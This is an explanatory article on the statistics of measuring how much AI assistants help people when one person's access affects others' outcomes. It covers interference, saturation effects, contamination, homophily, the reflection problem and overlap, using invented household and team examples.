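# Measuring the Real-World Uplift of AI Assistants When Users Affect One Another

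## What does uplift mean when one person's AI use changes another's outcome?

The uplift of an AI assistant is how much access to it changes people's outcomes, compared with a stated alternative such as a search engine or no tool. The outcome may be a test score or the time a programmer needs to fix a fault. Researchers usually measure uplift with a randomised experiment, in which they give the assistant to people chosen at random and subtract the average outcome of the people without it from the average outcome of the people with it.

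The subtraction assumes that giving the assistant to one person leaves everyone else's outcome unchanged. In households, teams and classrooms this is often false. If a student with an assistant explains the homework to a sister who has none, the sister's marks may go up too. Her marks are then higher than they would have been in a family without the assistant, so the gap between the two siblings understates what the assistant did for them.

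Statisticians call it interference when one person's treatment changes another's outcome. Much of the theory was developed decades before AI assistants, in work on vaccines, where vaccinating one person can keep a neighbour healthy. The effect on other people can be larger than the effect on the person treated. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a nationwide Facebook experiment in the United States in which some users could announce that they had voted and see how many others had. The feature produced about 60,000 extra votes among the people who had it, and contagion through their friends on the platform added another 280,000. A comparison limited to the people who had the feature would have counted less than a fifth of the total.

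Companies and governments increasingly rely on ordinary experiments when they decide how to release AI systems. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such experiments. Of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews, 15 were randomised trials with at least one group that had access to AI and one that did not, and the median study had 110 participants. The paper lists interference as one of nine methodological problems. It places interference in a middle category, for problems that earlier trials also faced but that the standard remedies do not solve when the treatment is a language model.

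### Treatments, potential outcomes and clusters

The word "uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several competing uses. RAND, a research organisation, has applied the word to any increase in human performance from AI access. The UK's AI Safety Institute uses it for the help that an AI system might give to people who want to do harm. OpenAI, which rarely uses the word, means the change in performance from one model version to the next. Uplift can also be zero or negative. Paskov and colleagues call the word a misnomer because it implies improvement, while some trials find no gain from access.

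In an uplift experiment, the treatment is access to the assistant. The treatment group gets access, and the control group works with the stated alternative. Each person has two potential outcomes: the score she would get with access, Y(1), and the score she would get without it, Y(0). Researchers can observe only one of these, because she either had the assistant that term or did not. But if people are randomly assigned to two large groups, the groups resemble each other in everything except access, so the control group's average can stand in for what the treatment group would have scored without the assistant.

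Writing down only two potential outcomes per person relies on an assumption that Donald Rubin, the statistician who built much of this framework, named the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). Its first part is that the treatment is the same for everyone who gets it. Updating the model halfway through a study violates this. The second part is that there is no interference. VanderWeele, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Halloran (2014) trace this idea to David Cox, who in 1958 described an experiment as free of interference when the result for one unit does not depend on which other units got the treatment.

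Without that second half, each person could have a different potential outcome under every possible assignment of access, and in a study of 1,000 people there are 2^1000 ways to hand out access. No data set is large enough to estimate that many quantities. Partial interference, a term that goes back to Michael Sobel in 2006, makes the problem manageable. It divides people into clusters, such as households or teams, and assumes that one person's access may affect others in the same cluster but no one outside it. Qu, Xiong and colleagues (2022) point out in *Efficient Treatment Effect Estimation in Observational Studies under Heterogeneous Partial Interference* that with N people in the study and n in each cluster, this reduces the potential outcomes per person from 2^N to 2^n, or four in a household of two. The assumption is rarely exactly true, since members of different households meet at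 school and at work.

If we also assume that only the number of other cluster members with access matters, not which ones, we can write a person's potential outcome as Y(z, g), where z is 1 if she has access and 0 if she does not, and g is the number of other members who have it. In a two-person household, Y(0, 1) is the score of someone who has no assistant but lives with someone who does. A spillover is an effect of g on a person's score.

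### How one person's access reaches another

The plainest way one person's AI use changes another's outcome is through shared help. One member of a household asks the assistant a question and passes on the answer or explanation, and co-authors do much the same with drafts. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) compares researchers whose papers show signs of AI writing with researchers whose papers do not, and some people in the second group have links to people in the first. When the study drops every comparison author with such a link at any time, the estimated productivity effects are still 25% for 2023 and 88% for 2025, so leakage into the comparison group did not create the result. The size of the leakage remains unknown, because excluding the connected authors does not bound it.

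Sharing an account is a cruder version of the same thing. The subscription belongs to the father, and the whole family types into it.

One person's use of an AI assistant can also make other people worse off. In a two-person office, the colleague with the assistant may take over the writing and leave the phone calls to the other, whose output then changes even though she never used the assistant. A programmer who produces twice as much code also doubles the amount someone else has to review. And when people compete for something in fixed supply, such as a job or a place on a course, an assistant that helps one person get it causes someone else to miss out.

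One person's AI use can affect someone they never meet. A patient who has prepared for an appointment with a chatbot might take up more of the doctor's time, or might teach the doctor something that helps the next patient. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a healthcare experiment, tested for such spillovers by comparing control patients, who saw the same physicians as the chatbot users, with a separate group of unexposed patients. It found no significant difference in any outcome. A small spillover could still exist, so the size of effect the comparison could have detected matters as much as the result.

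*Causal Diagrams for Interference* (Ogburn and VanderWeele, 2014) distinguishes three ways one person's treatment can affect another's outcome. In direct interference, the effect does not pass through the first person's own outcome, as when a brother reads the assistant's answer aloud to his sister. Contagion works through the first person's outcome, as when he learns the grammar and his sister then learns it from him. In allocational interference, the treatment changes who is grouped with whom, as when a manager puts everyone with an assistant on one project. The mechanism matters for when a study measures outcomes, because contagion takes time and a test on the same afternoon could miss it entirely.

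### One household, four experiments

Take a very large number of two-person households in which both members are learning the same language and sit the same test, marked out of 100. The numbers are invented. The average scores are:

- Y(0, 0) = 50 when neither member has the assistant
- Y(1, 0) = 60 for a member who has it while the other does not
- Y(0, 1) = 56 for a member who does not have it while the other does
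- Y(1, 1) = 62 when both have it

The assistant adds 10 points for someone who is the only user at home. Living with a user adds 6 points for someone without access and 2 points for someone with access.

Now let four teams of researchers measure the uplift, each with a properly randomised experiment and more households than they could ever need.

The first team randomises whole households. Every user lives with another user and scores 62, every non-user lives with a non-user and scores 50, and the difference is 12. The second team tosses a coin for each person. Half of its users live with a user and half do not, so the users average (60 + 62) / 2 = 61. The non-users are split the same way and average (50 + 56) / 2 = 53, so the difference is 8. The third team gives access to exactly one member of every household. Its users score 60, its non-users all live with a user and score 56, and the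 difference is 4. The fourth team recruits one member per household, randomises access among the recruits, and ensures the other member never gets it. Users score 60, non-users score 50, and the difference is 10.

| Who gets access | Users' average | Non-users' average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both members or neither | 62 | 50 | 12 |
| Each person separately, with probability one half | 61 | 53 | 8 |
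| Exactly one member of every household | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| One recruited member; the other never | 60 | 50 | 10 |

None of the four teams made a mistake in its randomisation or its arithmetic, and a larger sample would only pin down each figure more tightly. The disagreement comes from the company that users and non-users keep. Let p be the share of users whose housemate also has access, and q the share of non-users whose housemate has it. The users then average 60 + 2p and the non-users 50 + 6q, so every such experiment gives

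difference = 10 + 2p − 6q.

The first team has p = 1 and q = 0. The third is at the opposite extreme, with p = 0 and q = 1. Every other arrangement falls between 4 and 12.

The fourth team's 10 is the figure closest to what most published experiments measure. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay under supervision, with or without AI, and then tested them unaided. Access to AI raised their scores, and a smaller gain remained a week later. Because a proctor kept students from passing answers to each other during the task, the immediate result comes close to Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0), the assistant's effect on a student working alone. It does not measure the effect in a hall of residence, where students who have the assistant can pass answers to those who do not.

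Spillover can also push the difference the other way. Suppose two people apply for one job, and each has a 50% chance when they have equal tools. If only one has an assistant, that person's chance rises to 60% and the rival's falls to 40%. If an experiment assigns the assistant by a separate coin toss for each person, users have an average chance of (60 + 50) / 2 = 55% and non-users (50 + 40) / 2 = 45%, so the measured uplift is 10 percentage points. But if both applicants have the assistant, each is back at 50%.

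### Spillover and contamination

Control participants can also get access to AI on their own, which is called contamination. It is easy to confuse with spillover because both can raise the control group's outcomes above what they would have been without the assistant. In the notation above, contamination changes a person's z, while spillover changes g for a person whose z stays at 0.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of whether AI systems help people with chemical and biological threats, describes how control participants can end up using AI. Unlike control participants in a drug trial, who normally cannot buy the trial drug at a shop, those in an uplift study can go home and open a commercial chatbot. Even those who follow the rules may encounter AI in an ordinary web search, because search engines now include it.

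Suppose the first team randomises whole households, and in half of its control households both members use a free chatbot that is just as good as the assistant under test. Those people score 62 and the other controls score 50, so the control average is 56 and the measured difference falls from 12 to 6. Spillover caused a similar fall in the third team's experiment, from 10 to 4. The two reductions look alike in a results table but should be interpreted in opposite ways. The 6 points that a non-user gained from her housemate are a benefit of the assistant, and a fair account of its uplift has to include them. The points that control households gained from the free chatbot come from something else, and because of them the experiment compares the assistant with whatever people can already find instead of with no AI. That may be the comparison a buyer cares about, but the researchers need to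 say that they are making it.

Some cases look like both spillover and contamination. A control participant who logs into her brother's account benefits from his access, as in spillover, but she also uses the assistant herself, as in contamination. The label depends on whether the researchers define the treatment as being given access or as using the assistant.

"Contamination" can refer to control participants using AI or to physical contamination in the laboratory. As an example of the physical kind, *STREAM (ChemBio)* mentions a participant who contaminates a laboratory hood, the ventilated cabinet in which people handle samples, and so ruins the samples of those who use it next. This is a possible source of interference in the causal sense, but strictly only to the extent that AI access changes how often people contaminate the hood.

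*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore treats the two problems separately. It recommends monitoring what participants actually use and matching the unit of randomisation to the group within which people affect one another. Its template for a well-formed claim includes the population and task, the access condition, the size of the change with its uncertainty, the outcome, the counterfactual and the study period. For people who live or work together, the counterfactual should also specify whether those around them had access. For example, a comparison with students who had no assistant should state whether their housemates had one.

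### Average outcomes at a given saturation

Usually only some members of a cluster have access to an AI assistant. For example, a school might buy licences for a third of its pupils, or a firm might try the assistant with half of each team. The saturation, α, is the share of a cluster that has access, or the probability that each member gets it.

Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran, working on vaccine trials, published the standard definitions of effects at a given saturation in 2008. Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen and Tyler VanderWeele extended the approach in 2012. Park and Kang (2020), in *Efficient Semiparametric Estimation of Network Treatment Effects Under Partial Interference*, state the basic quantity in a form that works for clusters of any size. Fix one person's own access at z. Let every other member of the cluster get access independently, each with probability α. Then average the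 person's potential outcome over all the ways this can turn out, weighting each by its probability. If there are m other members and only their number of users matters, the result is

Ȳ(z; α) = Σ (from g = 0 to m) [m! / (g!(m − g)!)] · α^g · (1 − α)^(m − g) · Y(z, g).

In a team of four at α = 1/2, for example, a member's three colleagues include 0, 1, 2 or 3 users with probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. A two-person household has only one other member, and the sum shrinks to two terms:

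Ȳ(1; α) = 60(1 − α) + 62α = 60 + 2α

Ȳ(0; α) = 50(1 − α) + 56α = 50 + 6α

The first line is the average score of users when the other member has access with probability α, and the second is the same for non-users. If everyone, the person herself included, gets access with probability α, the average over the whole population is

Ȳ(α) = α(60 + 2α) + (1 − α)(50 + 6α) = 50 + 16α − 4α².

All the standard effects are differences between these averages. In the table, α is the higher saturation and α′ the lower one.

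| Effect | Definition | In the household example | With α = 1/2, α′ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Ȳ(1; α) − Ȳ(0; α) | 10 − 4α | 8 |
| Spillover on non-users | Ȳ(0; α) − Ȳ(0; α′) | 6(α − α′) | 3 |
| Spillover on users | Ȳ(1; α) − Ȳ(1; α′) | 2(α − α′) | 1 |
| Total | Ȳ(1; α) − Ȳ(0; α′) | 10 + 2α − 6α′ | 11 |
| Overall | Ȳ(α) − Ȳ(α′) | 16(α − α′) − 4(α² − α′²) | 7 |

The direct effect is the gain from one's own access while others' chance of access stays fixed. It falls from 10 to 6 points as saturation rises, because a person whose housemate already has the assistant gets part of the benefit anyway. The spillover effect holds a person's own access fixed and varies others' access. Without further specification, the term usually means the effect on people without access. The total effect combines both changes for someone who gains access while the saturation around her rises. The overall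 effect compares the average outcome under two policies, counting users and non-users together. Going from no access to a saturation of one half adds 11 points for those who become users and 3 points for those who do not, so the overall effect is the average of the two, 7 points.

The full-rollout effect is the overall effect between α = 1 and α′ = 0, which is Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = 12. The total effect between these extremes is also 12, because everyone goes from being a non-user among non-users to being a user among users.

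Names and signs vary across fields. *Methods for Assessing Spillover in Network-Based Studies of HIV/AIDS Prevention* also calls the direct effect "individual" and the total effect "composite". "Indirect effect" is a common synonym for spillover effect, but it is easily confused with the term in mediation analysis, where the indirect effect is the part of one person's effect that runs through an intermediate variable and the direct effect is the part that does not. Infection is a bad outcome, so *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* follows Hudgens and Halloran in subtracting the outcome of the vaccinated from that of the unvaccinated, which gives a protective vaccine a positive effect. For test scores it is more natural to subtract the outcome at lower saturation from the outcome at higher saturation, as Buchanan (2024) does in *Causal Inference with Interference*.

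The total effect can be correctly split into a direct part and a spillover part in two ways. One adds the direct effect at the higher saturation to the spillover on non-users, and the other adds the direct effect at the lower saturation to the spillover on users. For the full rollout, the first gives 6 + 6 and the second gives 10 + 2. Both total 12, but spillover is half of the benefit under the first split and a sixth under the second. Even when every number is known exactly, a report that quotes spillover's share of the benefit has to state which split it used.

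The word "saturation" is also ambiguous. "Half the household" can mean that each member has a 50% chance of access, or that exactly one of the two members has it. Under the first reading, the difference between users and non-users is 8, the direct effect at α = 1/2. Under the second, every non-user lives with a user and every user lives with a non-user, so the difference is 4, the user's own gain of 10 points minus the 6 points of spillover on the partner. The gap between the two readings shrinks quickly as clusters get larger. If exactly 15 pupils in a class of 30 have access, a user has 14 users among her 29 classmates and a non-user has 15, which will seldom make much difference.

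### Parents, children and other types

Y(z, g) treats all other members of the cluster as interchangeable, but Qu and colleagues point out that in a household, a parent's treatment may affect a child differently from a sibling's. They divide each cluster into types, such as parents and children, and let the effect depend on how many members of each type are treated. This leaves more quantities to estimate. In a household of two parents and three children, a child has 10 potential outcomes if only the number of other users matters, 18 if parents and siblings are counted separately, and 32 if every individual is counted separately.

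The example extends easily. Let each two-person household consist of a parent and a child, and let the average scores be as follows.

| Who has access | Child's score | Parent's score | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Only this person | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the other person | 60 | 52 | 56 |
| Both | 63 | 61 | 62 |

The last column matches the four earlier numbers, so every experiment described above would give the same result as before. But the spillover is unequal. A parent's access raises the score of a child without access by 10 points, as much as the child's own access would. A child's access raises the parent's score by 2 points, so the average of 6 describes neither effect.

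In the extreme case, influence runs in only one direction. Park and Kang describe a two-person household in which the second member's treatment affects the first member's outcome, but not the reverse. They suggest that vaccines can work like this, because a housemate's vaccination may help an unvaccinated person much more than a vaccinated one. A type can therefore be any observable trait that changes how much a person affects others or is affected by them, not just a family role. Qu and colleagues, for example, expect close friends to matter more than acquaintances.

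### Which effect a decision needs

Someone deciding whether to buy a licence for herself needs to know the direct effect at the saturation around her, which in the example is 10 points if her housemate has no access and 6 if he has. Whoever pays for the whole household needs to know the change in the two scores combined. They add up to 100 with no licence, 60 + 56 = 116 with one, and 124 with two, so the first licence adds 16 points and the second adds 8. More generally, in households at saturation α, giving a licence to a randomly chosen person without one raises her score by 10 − 4α points on average and her housemate's by 6 − 4α. An ordinary experiment does not measure the housemate's gain.

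A company deciding whether to launch the assistant to everyone needs the full-rollout effect. Suppose a launch is worthwhile only if it raises scores by at least 10 points per person. The team that tossed a coin for each person found 8, so the company would drop a product that raises scores by 12 at full rollout. In the job example the estimate is too high instead, since an apparent gain of 10 percentage points per user becomes zero once everybody has the tool. For a partial launch, say from a quarter of people to a half, the company needs the overall effect between those two saturations. In the household example it is 16 × 0.25 − 4 × (0.25 − 0.0625) = 3.25 points per person.

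The choice of whom to give access first is where spillover and its types matter most. Imagine 100 households and 100 licences:

- Both members of 50 households: 50 × 24 = 1,200 points gained in all.
- People drawn at random, each with probability one half: 200 × 7 = 1,400 points on average.
- One member of every household, chosen by lot: 100 × 16 = 1,600 points.
- The parent in every household: 100 × (10 + 10) = 2,000 points.
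- The child in every household: 100 × (10 + 2) = 1,200 points.

A study that measured only users' own gains would give no basis for choosing among these, because parents and children each gain 10 points from being the only user at home. Qu and colleagues say that a main use of estimating effects separately by type is deciding who gets a treatment when resources are limited.

For some decisions, an average over individuals is the wrong quantity. A team that writes one joint report has one outcome, so the question is how the report changes as two, three or all of its members get access to AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) raises the same issue for misuse, because the uplift of a group or institution that tries to do harm matters as well as that of its members. Political polarisation, an example from Bak-Coleman and colleagues, exists only at the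 group level, since it consists in how groups of people feel about one another.

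## When can spillover be told apart from similarity and shared circumstances?

Most people who use an AI assistant chose it themselves, so data about them is observational, meaning that no experimenter decided who got access. To estimate spillover from such data, researchers compare people whose housemates or colleagues adopted the assistant with people whose housemates or colleagues did not, but the two groups may have differed before anyone adopted it.

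The earlier example of two-person households learning a language changes if each household decides for itself whether to buy the assistant. In 40% of households one member buys it, and in the other 60% nobody does. The buying households are keener, and both members would score 5 points more than everyone else even without the assistant. A non-user who lives with a user then averages 56 + 5 = 61, while a non-user in a household without the assistant averages 50. Comparing these averages gives a naive spillover estimate of 11 points, but the true spillover is 6.

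Comparing the two members of the same buying household removes the head start, but it gives an estimate of 4 points, the same as in the earlier experiment that gave access to exactly one member of every household.

### Four conditions and a short proof

Let Z be a person's actual access, G the number of others in her cluster who actually have access, and Y her observed outcome. Let X stand for the covariates of everyone in the cluster, meaning characteristics such as age or earlier scores that were already fixed when people decided whether to adopt. Researchers can recover the average of Y(z, g) from observational data under four conditions, which Qu and colleagues state for clusters of any kind:

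- **Consistency.** If a person's actual access is z and g others have access, her observed outcome is Y(z, g).
- **Partial interference.** Access in one cluster does not change outcomes in another. If, in addition, only the number of other users matters, Y(z, g) is well defined.
- **Unconfoundedness.** Among clusters with the same X, the pattern of access across the whole cluster is unrelated to its members' potential outcomes.
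- **Overlap.** At every value of X, the combination of z and g has a probability above zero.

The proof takes three steps.

1. E[Y(z, g)] = E{ E[Y(z, g) | X] }. The overall average is the average of the averages at each value of X. This is true of any variable, so the step needs only that Y(z, g) is well defined, which partial interference and the counting assumption provide.
2. E{ E[Y(z, g) | X] } = E{ E[Y(z, g) | Z = z, G = g, X] }. By unconfoundedness, people who actually had the combination (z, g) have the same average potential outcome as everyone else with the same X. Overlap guarantees that such people exist.
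3. E{ E[Y(z, g) | Z = z, G = g, X] } = E{ E[Y | Z = z, G = g, X] }. By consistency, the potential outcome of these people is the outcome in the data.

The right-hand side of the last line contains only things a researcher can observe. Suppose the head start comes from an evening class that adds 10 points to the score of everyone who attends. In 70% of buying households both members attend, and so do both members in 20% of the others. Without the assistant, people who attend would average 58 and people who do not would average 48. The data then look like this:

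| | Non-user living with a user | Non-user living with a non-user | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attends the class | 64 | 58 | 6 |
| Does not attend | 54 | 48 | 6 |
| Both groups pooled | 61 | 50 | 11 |

Across all households 40% attend, so the formula gives 0.4 × 64 + 0.6 × 54 = 58 for Y(0, 1) and 0.4 × 58 + 0.6 × 48 = 52 for Y(0, 0), a difference of 6. If every buying household had attended the class and no other household had, the formula could not be used, because no one in the same row would be available for comparison.

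X has to include the covariates of the people around each person as well as her own. VanderWeele and colleagues point out in *Interference and Sensitivity Analysis* (2015) that even if each person's access were random given her own covariates, her potential outcomes could still be related to other people's access. If motivated people are more likely to buy the assistant, and living with a motivated person improves your marks, then your housemate's access will be associated with higher marks for you unless the researcher adjusts for your housemate's motivation as well as yours.

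### Shared accounts and joint adoption

Consistency fails when the records misstate who used the assistant. Suppose one member of each buying household owns the account, and a third of the other members also use it. The records list them as non-users, but they score 62 instead of 56 before any head start. The recorded non-users then average 58, and the estimated spillover is 8 points even after a perfect adjustment for the evening class. However, 8 is the right answer if the researcher defines the treatment as owning an account.

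The partial interference assumption fails when children from different households help one another at school. If this help matters only to children who get none at home, it might raise the comparison score from 50 to 52, which would shrink the estimated spillover from 6 to 4.

Joint adoption is a less familiar problem. It biases estimates even when the people who adopt are no different from those who do not. For example, a family discount might persuade both members of a household to buy the assistant without affecting anyone's marks in any other way. The discount would not bias a study without interference. Ortyashov and Ghassami (2025) show in *A Sensitivity Analysis Framework for Causal Inference Under Interference* that when there is interference, researchers have to adjust for common causes of a person's own treatment and other people's, even if those causes have no other effect on the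 outcome.

The household numbers show why. The earlier formula for the difference between users and non-users was 10 + 2p − 6q, where p is the share of users whose housemate has access and q is the share of non-users whose housemate has it. Suppose half of all people have the assistant. Each mixed household contains one user and one non-user, so q = 1 − p, and the formula becomes

difference = 8 + 4(p − q).

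The 8 is the direct effect at a saturation of one half. The second term is a bias, equal to the average spillover (4 points, halfway between the 2 for users and the 6 for non-users) times the degree to which housemates adopt together. If either factor is zero, so is the bias. Owusu and Avila Márquez (2026) prove in *Causal Identification under Interference* that, under any form of interference, the standard formulas for observational data give an average direct effect plus similar terms, each of which multiplies interference by dependence between people's treatments.

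The size of the bias depends on why people adopt together. Owusu and Avila Márquez simulated data modelled on a study of temporary-agency jobs in Tuscany, in which the job raised a worker's chance of a permanent contract by 0.18. The bias was zero when workers took agency jobs independently, 0.012 when whole postcode areas took them up together, and 0.158, almost as large as the effect, under a strong shock to the entire region. In the real data, about two-thirds of agency workers lived in the tenth of postcode areas with the highest take-up. This could be because those areas had more people suited to agency work or because neighbours recruited each other. Each worker's decision happened only once, so the two explanations can't be told apart from the data.

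A map of AI use by office or school would have the same ambiguity. *A Graphical Approach to Treatment Effect Estimation with Observational Network Data* (Spohn, Henckel and Maathuis, 2023) proves that ordinary adjustment can work in a single network, assuming that each person's treatment depends only on her own characteristics and independent chance. That assumption fails when colleagues copy each other's subscriptions or when a manager buys for several of them at once.

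### Homophily and contagion

Friends, couples and many teams choose one another, and people tend to choose others like themselves, a tendency sociologists call homophily. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (Ogburn, 2017) illustrates this with two invented students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because injuries have forced them both to give up running. Pat gains weight within months and Lee by the end of the year. To someone who does not know about the injuries, it looks as if Lee caught the weight gain from Pat.

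Suppose two programmers became friends because both like to automate tedious work. One starts using an AI assistant in the spring, and the other's output rises in the summer because she has been writing her own scripts. That rise could easily be mistaken for a spillover from the assistant.

Shared circumstances can also look like spillover, even when the people are not similar. In Ogburn's example, two students live in a neighbourhood where fast-food restaurants replace the grocery store and the gym. At work, a new manager might buy one programmer an AI assistant and also introduce weekly code reviews for the whole team. A second programmer, who has no assistant, then improves because of the reviews.

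A common remedy is to control for people's earlier outcomes, on the theory that these already reflect whatever made the people similar. This can fail because a trait can change an outcome long after the baseline measurement. When Pat and Lee met, for example, their weights did not yet reflect the effects their injuries would have later.

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, prove that observational data generally cannot separate influence between friends from similarity in unmeasured traits. Suppose Joey and Ian became friends partly because they are similar in some lasting trait that nobody has measured. Joey's behaviour last month is a clue to his trait, and therefore to Ian's, which affects what Ian does this month. So Joey's past behaviour predicts Ian's present behaviour even if neither influences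 the other. Controlling for Ian's own past behaviour does not solve the problem, and neither does assuming that all the relationships are linear. The problem goes away only if researchers measure the part of the trait that drives behaviour or the part that drives friendship. The same argument applies to spillover from AI use, with Joey's access to an assistant in place of his past behaviour.

Studying pairs of friends makes spillover hard to tell apart from similarity. Two strangers picked at random have unrelated traits, but friends' traits are related because those traits affected who became friends, and therefore which pairs were sampled. Assigning housemates by lottery would remove this homophily, but the housemates would still share circumstances such as a landlord and a broadband connection.

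One-sided friendships can look like evidence of influence even when there is none. Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler used such friendships to study the spread of obesity. They reasoned that if Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, whereas similarity should work equally in both directions. Shalizi and Thomas ran 5,000 simulations of 400-person networks with homophily but no influence. In about 77% of the runs, the link was stronger in the direction that influence would predict. The simulated people tended to name friends with average values of the trait, so the people named differed systematically from those naming them.

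Spillover can also be mistaken for the effect of a shared trait. In another simulation, Shalizi and Thomas assigned everyone an initial choice by coin toss and then let people copy their neighbours. Eventually a fixed trait predicted people's choices, although it had no effect on them, because people with the same trait were mostly copying one another. Similarly, a survey might find that lawyers favour one assistant and accountants another, even though nothing about either profession explains the difference.

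### The reflection problem

In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1991), the economist Charles Manski found that one kind of social effect can be impossible to recover even when all the covariates are measured and nobody shares an unmeasured trait or circumstance. This is the effect of a group's average behaviour on its members, as when pupils work harder because their classmates do.

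In a simple version of his model, a pupil's expected score is

E[y] = a + βȳ + γw,

where ȳ is the average score in the class, w is something that directly affects the pupil's own score, such as access to an assistant, and β is the pull of the class average. The class average comes from the same pupils. Averaging both sides over the class gives ȳ = a + βȳ + γw̄, where w̄ is the share of the class with access, and so ȳ = (a + γw̄)/(1 − β). Put that back into the first equation:

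E[y] = a/(1 − β) + [β/(1 − β)]γw̄ + γw.

If some schools give the assistant to whole classes and others to none, w and w̄ are always equal, and researchers can learn only the combined quantity γ/(1 − β). Suppose classes with the assistant score 12 points higher. The assistant might add 12 points to each pupil with no influence from classmates (γ = 12, β = 0), or it might add 6 points and the influence of higher-scoring classmates might double that (γ = 6, β = 1/2). Both explanations fit the data equally well, and data from more classes would not distinguish them.

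At the other extreme, if every class has the same share of users, β again cannot be estimated because the share never varies. Researchers can estimate it only if access varies within classes and the share varies between them. For example, if the estimated coefficients on w and w̄ are both 6, then β/(1 − β) = 1 and β = 1/2. This calculation assumes that classmates' access has no direct effect. If pupils pass on the assistant's answers, part of the coefficient on w̄ reflects those answers rather than the influence of the class average.

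Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, explains the name "reflection problem" with a mirror. Someone who knew nothing about optics and watched a person and their mirror image move together could not tell from the movements alone which one caused the other to move.

The reflection problem matters more for some decisions than for others. A school buying licences needs to know how scores change with the share of pupils who have access, but not whether the benefit comes from passed-on answers or a livelier class. A school that wants to know whether tutoring a few pupils would raise the others' scores needs β itself. Both need to know who belongs to the group. A programmer who spends her evenings on an online forum, for example, may look to people there rather than to her team. Manski showed that researchers who do not know which group people look to cannot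 infer it from behaviour, or even establish that a social effect exists.

### Overlap in a team of eight

Overlap may be the hardest condition to meet in all but the smallest groups. A team of 8 has 2^8 = 256 possible treatment vectors, or lists of who has access. If each person has access with probability 0.119, independently of the others, the chance that all seven of someone's colleagues have it is 0.119^7, about one in three million. The table shows what to expect in a study of 10,000 people in 1,250 such teams.

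| Colleagues with access | Probability | Expected number of people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.2% | 4,119 |
| 1 | 38.9% | 3,895 |
| 2 | 15.8% | 1,578 |
| 3 | 3.6% | 355 |
| 4 | 0.48% | 48 |
| 5 | 0.04% | 4 |
| 6 or 7 | 0.002% | 0.2 |

Such a study could provide a fair amount of evidence on the effect of having one or two colleagues with access, but almost none on the effect of having five. It could not estimate the effect of a full rollout, because that requires teams in which all eight members have the assistant, and only one team in 25 million would qualify. These figures are for the whole sample, but overlap has to hold at every value of X. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that overlap is harder to check under interference than in ordinary studies, because there are so many treatment combinations, and they leave the problem open.

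If firms buy the assistant for whole teams or not at all, a researcher can estimate the full-rollout effect, because there will be many teams where everyone has it. But the researcher cannot separate the direct effect from the spillover effect, because no team will have both users and non-users.

When a combination never occurs, researchers have to rely on an assumption to estimate its outcome. In *Policy effect evaluation under counterfactual neighborhood interventions in the presence of spillover*, Lee, Hettinger and Mitra (2023) studied Philadelphia's tax on sweetened drinks. Sales fell in the city and rose in the surrounding counties, where the drinks were untaxed. The researchers wanted to estimate what would have happened if those counties had taxed drinks too, but there was no taxed city with taxed neighbours to study. They assumed that, among places with similar characteristics, the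 sales gained by the counties were sales that the city would have kept.

In the household notation, their assumption is that Y(1, 1) = Y(1, 0) + Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0). For the language learners this gives 60 + 56 − 50 = 66. The true value is 62, because a user gains little from living with another user. A researcher with no data on two-user households would therefore estimate the full-rollout effect at 16 points instead of 12. A company that extrapolates from a pilot with one user per team makes the same assumption.

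### Counting users instead of listing them

Without further assumptions, each member of the team of 8 has 256 potential outcomes. Y(z, g) is based on the assumption that only the number of other users matters, which Hudgens and Halloran called stratified interference. This reduces the 256 outcomes to 16, because a person's own access has two possible values and the number of other users has eight, from 0 to 7. It also eases the overlap problem. The chance that one particular trio of a person's seven colleagues has access and the other four do not is about one in 1,000, but there are 35 possible trios, so the chance that exactly three colleagues have access is one in 28.

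A compromise is to divide a cluster into types, such as parents and children, and assume that only members of the same type are interchangeable. Qu and colleagues call this assumption conditional exchangeability. If the team has two senior and six junior members, a junior has 2 × 3 × 6 = 36 potential outcomes and a senior has 2 × 2 × 7 = 28. Stratified interference is the special case with a single type.

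These assumptions can be wrong, and the error can be large. Suppose that a team leader's access adds 8 points to a colleague's score, because the leader uses the assistant to write clearer instructions, and that anyone else's access adds 1. For an ordinary member with one leader and six other colleagues, giving a licence to a colleague at random adds (8 + 6 × 1)/7 = 2 points on average. But leaders tend to buy first. If the leader is the user in half of the teams with one user, a study that counts users without recording which members they are will report a benefit of 4.5 points, which is more than twice the benefit of giving a licence at random and just over half the benefit of giving it to the leader.

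Splitting people into too many types is also a problem, because each estimate then rests on fewer people. Qu and colleagues advise using the simplest structure that is still correct, and they offer statistical tests for choosing it. Types can also miss how people in a team are connected. *Higher-order Spillover Effects Under Partial Interference* (2026) criticises existing methods for ignoring the relationships inside a cluster. If a skill spreads from person to person, who talks to whom matters, and a count of users leaves that out. Researchers who have a map of the relationships can use an exposure mapping, which a later section explains.

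### Negative controls

Researchers can't prove from observational data that they have controlled for every relevant similarity and shared circumstance, but they can sometimes show that they haven't by using a negative control. This is a comparison in which the true effect is known to be zero. Ethan Cohen-Cole and Jason Fletcher applied a popular method for estimating friends' influence to American adolescents' acne, height and headaches, and found that all three appeared to spread between friends. Friends don't influence each other's height, so the method was picking up something other than influence.

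Egami and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2021), in *Identification and Estimation of Causal Peer Effects Using Double Negative Controls*, show that researchers can use two negative controls to correct the bias from an unmeasured confounder. One is an outcome that the treatment cannot affect, and the other is an exposure that cannot affect that outcome or the one being studied. Both must be related to the confounder.

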